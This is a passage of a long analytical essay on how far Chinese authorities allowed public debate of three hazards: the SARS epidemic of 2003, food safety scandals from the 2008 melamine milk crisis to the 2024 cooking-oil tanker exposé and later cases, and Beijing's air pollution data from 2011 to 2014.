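Zhang had been the personal physician of Jiang Zemin, Hu's predecessor, who still headed the military. Meng was an ally of Hu, so each leader's camp lost an official. The authorities then punished lower-ranking officials too, and by 8 May they had dismissed or penalised more than 120 officials around the country.

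### What the press could print

From late April the government published new figures every day. *Caijing*, *Sanlian Life Weekly* and *China Newsweek* wrote at length about Jiang's allegations, the dismissals and the weakness of rural health care (Iritani 2003). Reporting on other subjects also became more open. Newspapers attacked officials in Liaoning province for suppressing news that some 3,000 schoolchildren had been poisoned. On 2 May state media disclosed that 70 sailors had died in a submarine accident, and military analysts could not recall China openly reporting such a disaster before.

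Propaganda officials were steering coverage again within days. On 25 April Li Changchun, the Politburo member in charge of propaganda, told the Central Propaganda Department to make national unity and spirit the theme of SARS coverage. A written notice followed the next day, and on 1 May Hu called for a "people's war" on the disease. Newspapers could still print alarming numbers, but a newspaper that dwelt on the concealment now risked looking unpatriotic. Fewsmith concluded that the approach "allows for greater honesty but does not admit glasnost", the Soviet policy of openness under Mikhail Gorbachev.

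Ordinary people had much less protection than the magazines. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumours" by phone or online. On 23 April, three days after the health ministry had admitted to 339 SARS cases in Beijing, the *People's Daily* reported the arrest of a person there who had sent messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in the city.

### The closing in June

Some journalists lost their jobs during the opening. Xinhua fired two editors in April for publishing a SARS document, and *Southern Weekly* received a new editor-in-chief from Guangdong's propaganda department, which had enforced the original blackout. Officials also reprimanded *Beijing Xinbao*, a small newspaper, for covering the dismissals of Zhang and Meng too prominently. They closed it in June after it ran an essay listing the national legislature among "China's Seven Disgusting Things".

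The first clear sign of a ban on SARS coverage came on 20 June, when *Caijing*'s new issue reached subscribers but not newsstands. The issue also covered a Shanghai property scandal that may have involved senior officials, so SARS may not have been the reason it was missing from newsstands. The magazine denied being under any restriction. Within days, Voice of America's *China Cracks Down on Media, Text Messaging in Wake of SARS Epidemic* reported that SARS was again on a list of subjects the media could not cover. On 24 June the World Health Organization lifted its advice against travel to Beijing. In July propaganda officials told at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the government's handling of the epidemic.

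The length of the first interval depends on what counts as a restricting order. Li's instructions came five days after the 20 April press conference, but they steered coverage without forbidding it. The *Caijing* ban came 61 days after the conference, and the general closing followed only days later. The date of the ban is closer to what readers experienced, since magazines kept investigating the cover-up after April.

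On the five limits, the opening was uneven:

- **The hazard itself:** The press could describe the danger and its scale, using official figures. Private citizens who passed on their own information could face arrest.
- **Local blame:** Newspapers could fault local officials. They could also report the health minister's dismissal for negligence, so blame reached one central ministry, as it later did after the Wenzhou train crash.
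- **Central blame:** The leadership appeared in the press as the country's rescuer. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* found that nobody could discuss how censorship, the party or the central government had helped the virus spread.
- **Independent organisers:** Non-governmental organisations played almost no part in fighting the epidemic. The army told Jiang to stop talking to foreigners the day after his statement appeared, even though Chinese newspapers soon celebrated him.
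- **Collective action:** People did gather, but against quarantine measures. In late April thousands of residents of a town in Tianjin ransacked a building that they thought would house SARS patients, and several thousand people joined a violent protest in Zhejiang province.

The theory that officials close a debate when crowds form does not easily explain this case, because the magazines kept publishing for weeks after the protests. Lorentzen's theory that officials cap bad news does not fit easily either, because it predicts more tolerance as tension falls, and the ban came as the epidemic faded. But in June officials were also restricting stories about financial scandals and a death in police custody, so they may have worried more about the total amount of bad news than about SARS.

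### Jiang and the editors of *Southern Metropolis Daily*

Jiang was briefly a national hero, with his name on front pages and his picture on Beijing billboards. Jakes recalls no serious punishment for the SARS statement, although Human Rights Watch (2004) describes constant surveillance and harassment. In February 2004 Jiang wrote to China's leaders, asking them to reverse the official verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen protests. His operating rooms had received 89 people with gunshot wounds in two hours on the night of the killings.

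The authorities detained Jiang and his wife on 1 June 2004, three days before the Tiananmen anniversary. They never charged him, but they held him until 19 July, made him write daily reports on his thinking, and then kept him under house arrest. His Tiananmen letter explains the detention much better than his role in SARS does. His fame as the SARS doctor did not protect him once he raised a subject that the leadership had never opened to public debate. Jiang died in March 2023, and Jakes saw no mention of his death in the official media.

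The reasons for the prosecutions at *Southern Metropolis Daily* are harder to establish. On 26 December 2003, before the government had announced it, the paper reported a suspected SARS case in Guangzhou, the first new case in China since July. Eleven days later the authorities held its editor-in-chief, Cheng Yizhong, for eight hours and questioned him about the paper's finances. On 19 March 2004 a Guangzhou court sentenced the general manager, Yu Huafeng, to 12 years in prison for corruption, and a former editor, Li Minying, to 11 years for taking bribes. Police arrested Cheng the same day and held him for more than five months. An appeal court later cut Yu's sentence to eight years and Li's to six.

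The official explanation is ordinary corruption. According to *Court* (Song, 2004), a report in the state-run *China Daily*, the judges found that Yu had embezzled 580,000 yuan (about $70,000), shared it among the paper's editorial committee, and paid Li a further 800,000 yuan in bribes. Both men said the payments were lawful, routine staff bonuses. Chinese journalists familiar with the case said the evidence in court did not support the charges (*Two editors sentenced to lengthy prison terms*, Committee to Protect Journalists, 2004).

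Those who regard the charges as a pretext disagree about the motive. Employees told Radio Free Asia that Guangzhou officials wanted revenge for the paper's SARS coverage (*Guangzhou Southern Metropolis News Editor Sacked*, 2004). The Committee to Protect Journalists also points to the case of Sun Zhigang, a young designer detained by Guangzhou police and beaten to death in custody in March 2003. The paper broke the story, and the outcry led to the arrest of several local officials. The timing suggests that the SARS report was the trigger, but the Sun case had harmed Guangzhou officials more directly, and they could have acted for both reasons. If either account of revenge is right, the national opening that let the paper criticise local officials in 2003 did not protect it from them in 2004.

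### What lasted

The system for counting patients lasted longer than the freedom to write about them. Before SARS, disease figures were passed up through each level of government. In April 2003 Gao needed a week to check the number of cases with Beijing's 175 larger hospitals, according to the China Media Project. From 2004 hospitals could report individual cases online. The system cost 730 million yuan and by 2014 covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*.

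The government also issued emergency regulations in May 2003, after only two weeks of drafting, and revised the infectious disease law in 2004. Officials became more likely to be held accountable for failures in disease control. After SARS escaped from a laboratory in spring 2004 and infected nine people, the head of China's disease control centre and four colleagues were punished, according to *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004).

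SARS contributed less to China's rules on open government. Guangzhou adopted its disclosure rules in November 2002, before the crisis (Horsley 2003, *China's Pioneering Foray Into Open Government*). The epidemic probably strengthened the case for such rules. Shanghai's 2004 rules required the city to publish information about epidemics, and national regulations took effect in May 2008. But two years later, Horsley (2010) found in *Update on China's Open Government Information Regulations* that agencies were generally reluctant to release information about their operations and policies.

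After April 2003 officials were also expected to publish case numbers during an epidemic. The leadership accepted a practical argument from the epidemiologist Zeng Guang, that nobody could fight an epidemic without correct figures. On 28 April Zeng lectured Hu and his colleagues for 40 minutes. He later told Beijing Review for *The Hot Zone* (2013) that he saw Hu nod at the idea of publicising the state of the outbreak. Zeng's argument is a stronger reason for telling Beijing the truth than for telling the public. The new regulations required officials to report honestly but gave citizens no matching right to be informed. Local officials still answered to their superiors and could gain by hiding bad news, and early warning failed again in Wuhan in 2019–2020.

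### Breakthrough or crisis management

After the dismissals, many analysts predicted that SARS would speed up political reform in China, as the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 had in the Soviet Union (The Japan Times, 2003). They had some grounds for hope, since the leadership had removed a minister over a public failure and journalists were exposing police brutality as well as the epidemic. Even in June, *Caijing*'s editor, Hu Shuli, was optimistic that most authorities were coming to see the need for a watchdog press.

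Richard Bush of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Voice of America that the leaders had already lost control of the news and had chosen "temporary transparency" to limit the embarrassment. The China scholar Richard Baum instead told Iritani that Hu and Wen had gone further than some of their colleagues would accept, which would mean the opening was sincere but weakly supported. But according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, Hu himself had confirmed by the end of 2003 that strict control of the media would continue.

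The opening of the press is better understood as crisis management. The propaganda authorities had prepared a new line within five days, and they restored the ban on SARS coverage in the same week that foreign health officials declared Beijing safe to visit. By then the government no longer needed candour to win back foreign confidence or persuade people to accept quarantine. The change lasted longer in disease control, because accurate figures remained useful to the government after the emergency.

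## Food safety, from tainted milk in 2008 to cooking-oil tankers in 2024

The press could discuss SARS fairly freely for about two months, but food safety has lasted much longer as a subject. China's leaders took it up after a scandal over poisoned baby formula in 2008, and newspapers were still exposing unsafe food in 2024, when reporters followed tanker trucks that carried cooking oil straight after carrying fuel. But food was off limits during the summer of 2008, and officials have stopped victims who organised. They have praised some citizens who gathered their own evidence, while censors silenced others.

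### Tainted milk and the Beijing Olympics

Melamine is a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical used to make plastics. The standard test for protein in milk measured nitrogen, so dealers could water down milk and add melamine to hide the dilution. The chemical formed kidney stones in babies who drank little besides this milk.

Parents began complaining to Sanlu, one of China's largest makers of baby formula, in December 2007. On 1 August 2008, a week before the Olympics opened in Beijing, tests confirmed melamine in the company's products. The next day, Sanlu told the government of its home city, Shijiazhuang, and asked for help controlling the media. The city did not tell the province until 9 September.

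Newspapers could not warn parents either. A leaked list of 21 reporting rules for the Beijing Olympics included a ban on all food safety stories. Fu Jianfeng, an editor at *Southern Weekly*, later wrote on a blog that the paper had heard in July about babies with kidney stones but could not investigate because of the Games.

In early September some papers reported clusters of sick babies but blamed only "a certain brand". On 11 September Jian Guangzhou, a reporter at Shanghai's *Oriental Morning Post*, named Sanlu. That evening the health ministry said it suspected the company's formula, and Sanlu announced a recall. This was six days before the Paralympics closed on 17 September, although the journalist Isabel Hilton said in a 2024 ChinaFile discussion that the authorities suppressed the scandal until the Paralympics were over. Even so, parents had kept buying the formula for nearly six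 weeks after the company knew what was in it.

Coverage then became intense. On 16 September the national quality regulator reported finding melamine in formula from 22 companies. Reporters visited the stations where dealers collected milk, and asked why the regulator had exempted Sanlu from routine inspections. The regulator's head, Li Changjiang, resigned on 22 September. By December the health ministry had counted about 294,000 babies with urinary problems, nearly 52,000 of whom had needed hospital treatment. It had also counted six deaths that the formula may have caused.

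Within weeks, propaganda officials told editors to rely on reports from Xinhua, and local justice officials pressed volunteer lawyers to stop advising families. Courts at first declined to accept the families' lawsuits. State media still covered the case, reporting in January 2009 that a court had jailed Sanlu's chairwoman for life and sentenced others to death.

### Zhao Lianhai and the parents

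In 2008 Zhao Lianhai, a Beijing father whose son had developed kidney stones, set up a website where parents of sick children could compare diagnoses and discuss compensation. The official scheme offered 200,000 yuan for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for a milder one, but many parents wanted more money and a guarantee of long-term medical care. At the start of January 2009 police detained Zhao and several other parents shortly before a planned press conference.

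Police detained Zhao again that November. A year later a Beijing court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The evidence included a restaurant meal with about a dozen parents, a protest sign he had held up outside a court, and interviews with reporters. The authorities announced his medical parole in December 2010, after an outcry, especially in Hong Kong.

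Officials had long since conceded that the formula was dangerous, so the danger can hardly explain why Zhao was prosecuted. A new food safety law had also been in force for five months when police detained him. The case fits King and colleagues' finding that censors react more to organisers and gatherings than to criticism, although this gathering was only a dozen people at a restaurant.

Jian Guangzhou, who had published the company's name, received much online abuse and left journalism in 2012, according to China Digital Times.

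### How leaders made food a standing subject

The Food Safety Law of 2009 replaced an older food hygiene law. It required national safety standards and recalls, and let buyers of unsafe food claim ten times the price. It also required the news media to practise "supervision by public opinion" of food violations. This was the party's term for acceptable criticism, and editors could now cite a law that used it.

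In April 2011, Premier Wen Jiabao told government advisers that food scandals showed how far honesty and morals had declined. He listed poisoned milk powder, pork from pigs fed an illegal drug, cooking oil recycled from waste, and dyed steamed buns. Editors could then agree that these things had happened without getting into trouble, but Wen had also given them an approved explanation, dishonest traders, that left out the political system.

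Xi Jinping went further at a conference on rural policy in December 2013, calling for the strictest standards, supervision, penalties and accountability. He warned that if the party continued to fail at food safety, "people will begin to question whether we are qualified to govern China" (translation by China Digital Times). Journalists could cite this warning to justify exposés, and censors could cite it to justify suppressing them, since it implied that any food scandal could threaten the party.

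The revised Food Safety Law of 2015 encouraged public scrutiny of food safety but also limited it. The law raised fines to as much as 30 times the value of the goods, promised rewards to whistleblowers and banned employers from retaliating against them. It kept the clause on media supervision but added that reports must be truthful and fair. Only the authorities could issue national risk warnings or publish findings on major accidents, and police could punish people who invented or spread false information about food.

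Food safety suits public debate opened by the leadership because most cases have a company or a county to blame and a rule to tighten. Permission to debate was less secure when a food question touched national policy, as in the dispute over genetically modified crops.

### The tanker scandal, day by day

In May 2024 reporters from the *Beijing News*, a newspaper under the city's propaganda office, began following tanker trucks. On 18 May one truck unloaded coal-derived oil in the port of Qinhuangdao. On 21 May, without having been cleaned, it loaded nearly 32 tons of soybean oil at a plant owned by the private Hopefull Grain and Oil Group. A driver called the practice an open secret. The only national standard for transporting edible oil in bulk was a recommendation, according to a partial translation of the story in China Media Project's *Rare Front Page Report* (2024). Sixth Tone's *How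 Cooking Oil Became a Red-Hot Food Safety Issue in China* (2024) reports that skipping the cleaning saved 300 to 900 yuan a trip.

On 2 July 2024 the *Beijing News* ran a front-page story by a team led by Han Futao on cooking oil carried in fuel tankers, with more than 5,000 words inside. It named a subsidiary of Sinograin, the state company that manages China's grain reserves. Sinograin announced on 6 July that it was inspecting the whole company. Reuters' *China state media slams Sinograin over alleged use of fuel tankers* (2024) reported that the state broadcaster CCTV called the practice "tantamount to poisoning" on 8 July. After CCTV's criticism, other outlets had clear permission to join in.

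On **9 July**, the food safety office of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a joint investigation by several departments. Around the same time, Gao Jianli, an amateur investigator, posted a video on Bilibili. Gao had worked out the number plate of a truck in the story and entered it in a publicly available logistics app, which showed the truck's movements over six months. It had crossed eight provinces, carrying cooking oil and liquid made from coal to customers that included Sinograin. The video had a million views within 12 hours.

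So many people tried the app that it stopped letting the public track trucks. China Digital Times dates this to 10 July. *Summer Olympics underway, Food security scandals set off public outcry* (Wang, 2024), a Freedom House bulletin, gives 11 July and adds that the company mentioned a system upgrade. On 11 July Bilibili blocked Gao's video. An article about the app in the *21st Century Business Herald*, a financial daily, was also removed. A hashtag about carcinogens in Japanese cooking oil suddenly rose to third among Weibo's trending topics, and users suspected a deliberate distraction.

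Radio Free Asia reported on 12 July that Han's Weibo account had disappeared and that searches for Han's name together with the newspaper's returned no results. It is unclear who closed the account. The nationalist commentator Sima Nan had called for an investigation of Han and suggested, without evidence, that hostile foreign forces were behind the story. The party's Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July for its Third Plenum, a major policy meeting. That week the business magazine *Caixin* reported that ships also alternated between carrying cooking oil and chemicals, sometimes with fake cleaning certificates. A captain quoted by China Digital Times said that such a certificate had cost up to 3,000 yuan before the scandal and now cost more than 10,000. The *Caixin* report soon disappeared too, and Weibo blocked at least six related hashtags.

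Around 10 July the censorship still looked mild. Wang Xiangwei, a journalism professor in Hong Kong, said in the South China Morning Post article *Cooking oil scandal may prompt China to tighten food safety policies* (2024) that people could post sarcastic comments and that Beijing seemed to be "facing this problem head-on". Within two days the censorship no longer looked mild, although the original article exposing the scandal was still online in August.

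No leaked order explains the deletions, so the first of the two intervals used to measure durability can only be estimated. The first well-documented removals came about nine days after the front page and two or three days after CCTV's attack. The second interval, which would have ended with a general removal of independent material, never ended. No crowd was forming, which counts against the idea that censors act only to prevent crowds. The approaching plenum and the reporting's move from two trucks towards the whole trade are better explanations.

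### Two truckloads

The State Council's food safety office published its findings on 25 August, 54 days after the exposé. Investigators confirmed the newspaper's report on both trucks and traced all of the roughly 70 tons of contaminated oil. About half never reached users, 11 tons went into animal feed, and people in Inner Mongolia bought more than 20 tons. The owner of one truck had forged cleaning receipts. The two producers had already been fined 2.86 million and 2.51 million yuan. The office said inspections nationwide had found no similar cases, according to Sixth Tone's *Cooking Oil Scandal* (2024). The authorities punished ten people and seven companies in all, according to Caixin's *Multiple Individuals, Companies Punished Over Tainted Vegetable Oil Scandal* (2024).

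Gao's deleted video was relevant to the official count of two contaminated loads because it showed one truck alternating between fuel and food for months. The video does not prove that other loads were contaminated, since the tracking app recorded the truck's position but not whether anyone washed the tank. But people could have used it to identify which trips to ask about. Once the tracking function was gone, outsiders had no practical way to check the official count.

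The government later did more than the official finding seemed to call for, which suggests that it saw a wider problem than two dishonest truckers, much as the *Beijing News* story had implied. In October 2024 it issued a compulsory standard for transporting edible oil in bulk, in force from February 2025, according to ChemLinked's *China investigation revealed contamination of edible oils with residual chemical oils* (2024). In September 2025 the national legislature amended the Food Safety Law to require permits for tankers that carry important liquid foods, and banned those tankers from carrying anything except food. The State Administration for Market Regulation and two other agencies applied the permit rule from 1 July 2026.

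On the five limits, the two scandals compare as follows.

| Limit | Baby formula, 2008–2010 | Cooking oil, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | Closed during the Olympics, then open, with official casualty figures | Open for the trucks in the exposé; evidence of a wider problem disappeared |
| Local blame | Open: Sanlu, and Shijiazhuang's mayor and party secretary, who both lost their posts | Open: the truckers, the two producers and officials in Xingtai, where the logistics firms were based |
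| Central blame | A national regulator took the blame; the leadership did not | State media attacked a centrally owned company; users mocked lax national regulation |
| Independent organisers | Prison for Zhao and pressure on the families' lawyers | Gao's video blocked; no victims' group known |
| Collective action | Police detained parents before a press conference | No known attempt |

The right-hand column is weak evidence about how officials would now treat victims who organize. Nobody could tell whether the oil had made them ill, so there was no group of families for someone like Zhao Lianhai to bring together. The belief that officials would still stop such an organizer rests on the 2008 case and the general tightening since then.

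### Rumour rules and a shrinking press

Some observers think the permission to discuss food was almost useless by 2024. Bandurski, in the same ChinaFile discussion as Hilton, wrote that the tanker report broke a decade of virtual silence on food and many other matters of public concern. China had far fewer investigative reporters than in 2008, and exposing a tanker requires someone to follow it for days. China Media Project suggests that a more active press might have revealed the practice much earlier.

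Bandurski also says that county governments and police departments now often control the first release of news about their own failures, and that even Xinhua may simply rely on their announcements. In June 2023 a student in Nanchang found what looked like a rat's head in a canteen meal. The canteen said it was duck neck, the local food regulator agreed, and students received reminders not to discuss it online. The photographs had already spread, and after weeks of national ridicule provincial investigators concluded that it was a rodent's head.

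The rules against rumours add a legal risk for people who warn others about unsafe food. In 2017 the State Council's food safety office and nine other departments issued a notice on controlling food rumours. In 2023 the CAC told independent accounts to name their sources when they post about public events. Many food rumours are false, such as a 2017 claim that dried seaweed was made of plastic, and they can ruin honest producers. But an ordinary person who sees something disgusting in a kitchen can rarely prove it, and may stay silent for fear of a visit from the police.

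CCTV's *涉企谣言怎么防？* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Shanghai police detained someone who had posted an AI-made video of a courier putting spilled noodles back into their box. The person had hidden the label marking the video as AI-made. Police also punished two people for commenting that they had done the same as the courier. By mid-August the city's police had dealt with more than 140 cases of rumours about companies and penalised more than 180 people. Acting against a faked video is reasonable, but punishing the comments under it could discourage couriers from admitting to real incidents.

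Yaling Jiang, another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion, takes a more favourable view. Jiang writes that many Chinese people believe they have a right to demand an answer about food, and the state will give them one, which is why nobody took down the *Beijing News* article. The fall in the number of exposés is also hard to interpret, because inspections have improved and food has probably become safer. On balance, the critics are right that the permission had shrunk, since in 2024 it depended on a handful of reporters and was at its fullest for only about a week. They go too far if they mean that it no longer had any effect, because a single newspaper story led to a cabinet-level investigation and a change in the law.

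### Citizens who investigate food

Two cases from August 2026 suggest that officials do not forbid all independent evidence-gathering. On 3 August, The Paper published a month-long undercover investigation of antibiotics in farmed bullfrogs, which its reporters had carried out with a public-interest group. Some frogs from online shops contained antibiotics at more than five times the legal limit, according to *Southern Metropolis Daily*'s *抗生素超标牛蛙下架* (2026).

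On 22 August a blogger known as Brother Qi posted a video from Kangbao county in Hebei province, where traders were dipping cabbages in formaldehyde to keep them fresh. County officials confirmed the practice the same day, and police took action against the people involved (Global Times, *Hebei local authorities confirm online reports of wholesaler using formaldehyde*, 2026). By the next day three national agencies had told local authorities to trace the cabbages (Chen, *Beijing News*, 2026).

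The blogger Brother Qi, who had 4.3 million followers, was only partly independent. CCTV had praised the blogger, and in February 2026 Henan province's environment department had appointed the blogger a civilian supervisor, as Cover News reported in *“甲醛白菜”爆料博主被聘为环保监督员* (2026). Even so, the blogger told an interviewer on the portal NetEase of fearing revenge.

Several differences could explain why officials confirmed this video and Bilibili blocked Gao's. The cabbage traders worked in one county, and police could close the case quickly. Gao's evidence came out a few days before a plenum and pointed to buyers in several provinces, including a central state company. Gao also showed a large audience a method they could repeat on other trucks. These differences all suggest that a citizen is safer giving officials a culprit than a way to measure the problem, but two videos are too few to show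 which difference mattered most.

China's leadership still raises food safety itself. In October 2026 the party's central legal affairs commission published a guideline calling for tougher penalties, with meat, school meals and vegetables among its priorities, according to *China steps up crackdown on food safety crimes* (2026). Yet years of permitted reporting on food hazards have not always removed them. Radio Free Asia had reported the same use of formaldehyde on cabbages in Shandong province in 2012, when people in the trade called it an unwritten rule. Huang Yanzhong, a health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the broadcaster that crackdowns after each scandal cannot end the practice, because cheating costs little, traders seldom get caught and proper refrigerated transport is expensive.

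## Air pollution, 2011 to 2014: how smog became a permitted subject

Anyone in Beijing could see the smog, but not how harmful it was. Its most dangerous part is PM2.5, airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which can pass through the lungs into the blood. Before 2012 the public had almost no official figures for PM2.5, and officials and newspapers often called the smog "fog". On 27 November 2011, for example, newspapers and the national weather service blamed fog for flight delays across northern China, although satellite images showed extreme pollution (Barwick, Li and colleagues, *From Fog to Smog*, 2019).

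### A monitor on the embassy roof

From 2000 the environment ministry published a daily index for major cities based on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which includes coarser particles. Beijing counted each day that met the standard as a "blue sky day", and the official total rose from 100 in 1998 to 286 in 2010. In *Beijing's hazardous blue sky*, Andrews attributed about 71 of the extra days in 2010, more than a third of the gain, to changes in where the city measured pollution. The city shut its two most polluted stations in 2006, and in 2008 it began monitoring beyond the sixth ring road, 15 to 20 kilometres from the centre.

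In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing put a PM2.5 monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter, and Chinese users copied them to Weibo. Andrews compared the embassy's readings with the city's figures from January 2010 to October 2011. The city reported good or excellent air on nearly 80% of days, while the embassy's readings exceeded the American safety standard on more than 80%.

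The embassy's figures came from one monitor, which cannot represent a whole city, and its hourly posts made the air sound worse than a daily average would. In the first ten months of 2011, 57 days had at least one "hazardous" hour, but only 17 were hazardous on average. China also used more lenient labels, so some of the disagreement was about wording. But Andrews had used daily averages and still found a very large gap. Readings reported in a leaked embassy cable (Scoop's *Cablegate*), AFP's *China pollution anger spills into state media* (2013) and *Air Quality App Stops Providing Data From U.S. Embassy* (2014) show that the gap persisted for years.

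| Date | US Embassy monitor | Official Chinese assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 November 2009 | 500, the top of the index | "Lightly polluted", changed to "moderately polluted" on 8 November |
| 14 January 2013 | 335, "hazardous" | 183, "light pollution" |
| 10 November 2014 | "Very unhealthy" by 9 p.m. | "Lightly polluted" |

The readings were politically awkward because anyone with a phone could use them to check a government claim within the hour. In July 2009 a Foreign Ministry official complained to the embassy that the readings caused "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences", according to leaked cables cited in the Los Angeles Times' *China to foreign embassies* (2012).

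### The campaign for PM2.5 data

In November 2011, tens of thousands of people called for more accurate air pollution measurements in a Weibo poll run by the property developer Pan Shiyi (The Ecologist's *Beijing's blue skies...or little white lies?*). Within two days, a deputy environment minister admitted that Beijing relied on a "limited" system, according to NASA's *Crazy bad air*. The government already planned to report PM2.5, but not until 2016.

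Volunteers were by then measuring the pollution themselves. Xu (2014), in *Communicating the Right to Know*, interviewed leaders of small environmental groups in Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan, Wenzhou and Chongqing that tested the air with handheld devices and posted the results. The Beijing group, Daerwen, started in mid-2011 and lent its equipment to any resident who wanted to keep an "air quality diary". A device could cost 25,000 yuan, and the Wenzhou group paid for its equipment largely by selling more than 1,300 boxes of oranges. The groups took their slogan, "I Gauge Air Quality for My Motherland", from a newspaper headline that played on a 1950s propaganda phrase. They presented themselves as nature lovers helping the country, much as the journalists Repnikova describes presented criticism as advice.

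They also knew roughly what the government would tolerate. Some organisers told Xu they did not want to draw a big crowd, because the authorities might step in. Police in Shanghai kept telephoning activists to discourage them, and the Chongqing group stopped posting American readings alongside its own to avoid a confrontation with the local government. When the sky over Wuhan turned yellow on 11 June 2012, the local group posted hourly readings more than ten times the normal level and called on the city to explain. The city blamed burning straw in other provinces, and police detained two people for inventing rumours online.

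The campaign got much of what it asked for. In January 2012 Beijing began publishing trial PM2.5 readings from one station, across town from the embassy. That year the environment ministry set the first national limits for PM2.5 and told the largest cities to apply them well before the nationwide deadline of 2016. In May Wuhan's environmental bureau agreed to the volunteers' request to publish its data. But the ministry still wanted to be the only source. In June the deputy minister Wu Xiaoqing publicly demanded that American diplomats stop releasing their readings, saying the releases broke diplomatic conventions and Chinese environmental rules.

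### January 2013 and the "war on pollution"

By 31 December 2012 the ministry had connected monitors in 74 major cities to a public website that showed PM2.5 and five other pollutants in real time. Less than two weeks later, northern China had some of the worst smog on record. On the weekend of 12 and 13 January, Beijing's PM2.5 index reached 755, on a scale where 300 is already dangerous (Reuters' *Chinese media urges action on air pollution*).

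CCTV gave much of its main evening news to the smog on both days. On Monday 14 January the *People's Daily* ran a front-page editorial headed "Beautiful China Starts With Healthy Breathing". The *Global Times*, a nationalist party tabloid, argued that society should decide how to balance the environment against development, according to the newsletter Sinocism (2013). *China Youth Daily*, another state-run paper, went furthest, writing that the poisonous air was forcing people to rethink China's "widespread, messy development model", as quoted in *China Allows Media to Report Alarming Air Pollution Crisis* (2013). Earlier that month, propaganda officials had forbidden journalists to discuss the protest at *Southern Weekly*, so the press had not become freer in general.

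Observers at the time disagreed about who had opened the subject. *China Lets Media Report on Air Pollution Crisis* (Wong, 2013) attributed the coverage partly to days of non-stop discussion on microblogs. The Washington Post editorial *China clears the air* (2013) concluded that the propaganda organs had "essentially surrendered to public sentiment". Others wondered whether China's new leaders, who had taken over the party two months earlier, wanted to use the crisis to push through economic reforms.

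The ministry had been installing the new monitors since May 2012, so "surrender" is too strong a word for what happened in January 2013. Before the smog arrived, it had already decided to publish hourly figures, and once they were public, newspapers had little reason not to report them. But that decision followed the public campaign of 2011. Users and volunteers raised the subject, the ministry gave them official figures to use in their arguments, and party newspapers then made it safe for other editors to cover it.

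The most senior leaders were the last to endorse smog as a public subject. In September 2013 the State Council issued an action plan with targets for cutting PM2.5 by 2017. Premier Li Keqiang addressed smog in March 2014 at the Two Sessions, a time when officials usually want less bad news. He called it "nature's red-light warning against inefficient and blind development" and declared a "war on pollution", a phrase Xi Jinping later repeated.

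### What people did with the readings

The ministry extended its monitoring network in three waves, and by November 2014 it had more than 1,400 stations covering about 98% of the population. Barwick and colleagues used the staggered schedule as a natural experiment. Cities joined according to their administrative rank and older official lists, so the date a city's readings became public was unrelated to how dirty its air was that week. The economists could therefore compare how people responded to pollution before and after they could look it up. They measured pollution with satellite data, which were available throughout.

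They matched these measurements with a 1% sample of China's bank cards, deaths in an area of 73 million people, and air purifier sales in 50 cities. Before a city joined, shopping hardly varied with pollution. Afterwards, a 10% rise in pollution reduced card purchases by roughly 0.3%. People put off trips to supermarkets and restaurants, but not cancer treatment or bill payments. Purifier sales nearly doubled within a year.

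The link between pollution and deaths also weakened, mostly among people over 60. Barwick and colleagues valued the health benefits at 122 billion yuan a year or more, at least ten times the cost of the programme and of people's precautions. The benefits came from people avoiding more of the polluted air, since the readings had not made it cleaner.

The study's results for housing are less certain. Before the readings became public, being within three kilometres of a major polluter made no difference to the price of a new home in Beijing. Afterwards, new homes that close sold for 9% less than those farther away. But this part of the study covers only Beijing, which began publishing the new data just before the January smog, so buyers may have been reacting to the smog and the press coverage as much as to the readings.

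### False reports and automatic monitors

Under the old system, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the ministry, which did not check them. Local governments appointed the heads of these bureaus, and local officials' promotions depended on economic growth and on meeting targets set by Beijing. The bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number.

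Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, estimated how much local officials had misreported pollution. The "principal" in the title is the central government, and its "agents" are local officials, whose work it cannot easily observe. The new stations sent their data straight to the ministry, and the system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations conflicted. The researchers identified the day each of 123 cities switched to the new system, then compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after. They studied PM10 because the instruments used to measure it had stayed the same. If officials had been reporting honestly, the readings should not have changed abruptly at the switch.

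When cities switched to automated monitoring, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellites showed no sudden change in the haze. The average of the individual cities' jumps was slightly smaller, around 30%, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The researchers could make separate estimates for 74 cities and found clear under-reporting in 33 of them. In 12 cities the gap was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to under-report more.

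Cities could switch before their deadline, so a dishonest city might have picked a season when cleaner air would disguise the jump. Greenstone and colleagues therefore also examined cities that had switched exactly on the deadline. The jump is not evidence of how each city had cheated. The new rules required 20 hours of readings a day instead of 12, so part of the jump may come from hours that officials had previously left out, whether or not they meant to deceive.

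These results help explain why the central government benefited from openness about smog. It had set local officials pollution targets but had been judging them on figures they supplied themselves. In Lorentzen's theory, the central government tolerates investigative reporters because they tell it what local officials hide. Air monitors can also provide such information, every hour and from hundreds of cities, without interviews or inquiries into causes.

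The central government could, however, have obtained honest figures without publishing them, because the ministry could have kept the automatic readings to itself. Greenstone and colleagues measured the combined effect of automation and publication, so they cannot show that public scrutiny made local officials more honest. They say the government published partly to regain the trust of residents, who already had the embassy's numbers. Publication also made it harder for mayors to deny the problem, because residents could look up the readings.

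The ministry let private developers stream its data, and dozens of phone apps did so. Unlike the truck-tracking app in the cooking-oil scandal, the air apps used data that the ministry controlled, and their figures mostly put pressure on city governments.

### What officials still suppressed in 2014

Smog remained open to public debate for much longer than SARS had. The earliest well-documented order against reporting on it dates from 13 February 2014, 13 months after the *People's Daily* editorial, though earlier orders may never have leaked. Through the end of 2014, officials did not generally remove independent material about smog. The largest test of this tolerance, the documentary "Under the Dome", was released two months later.

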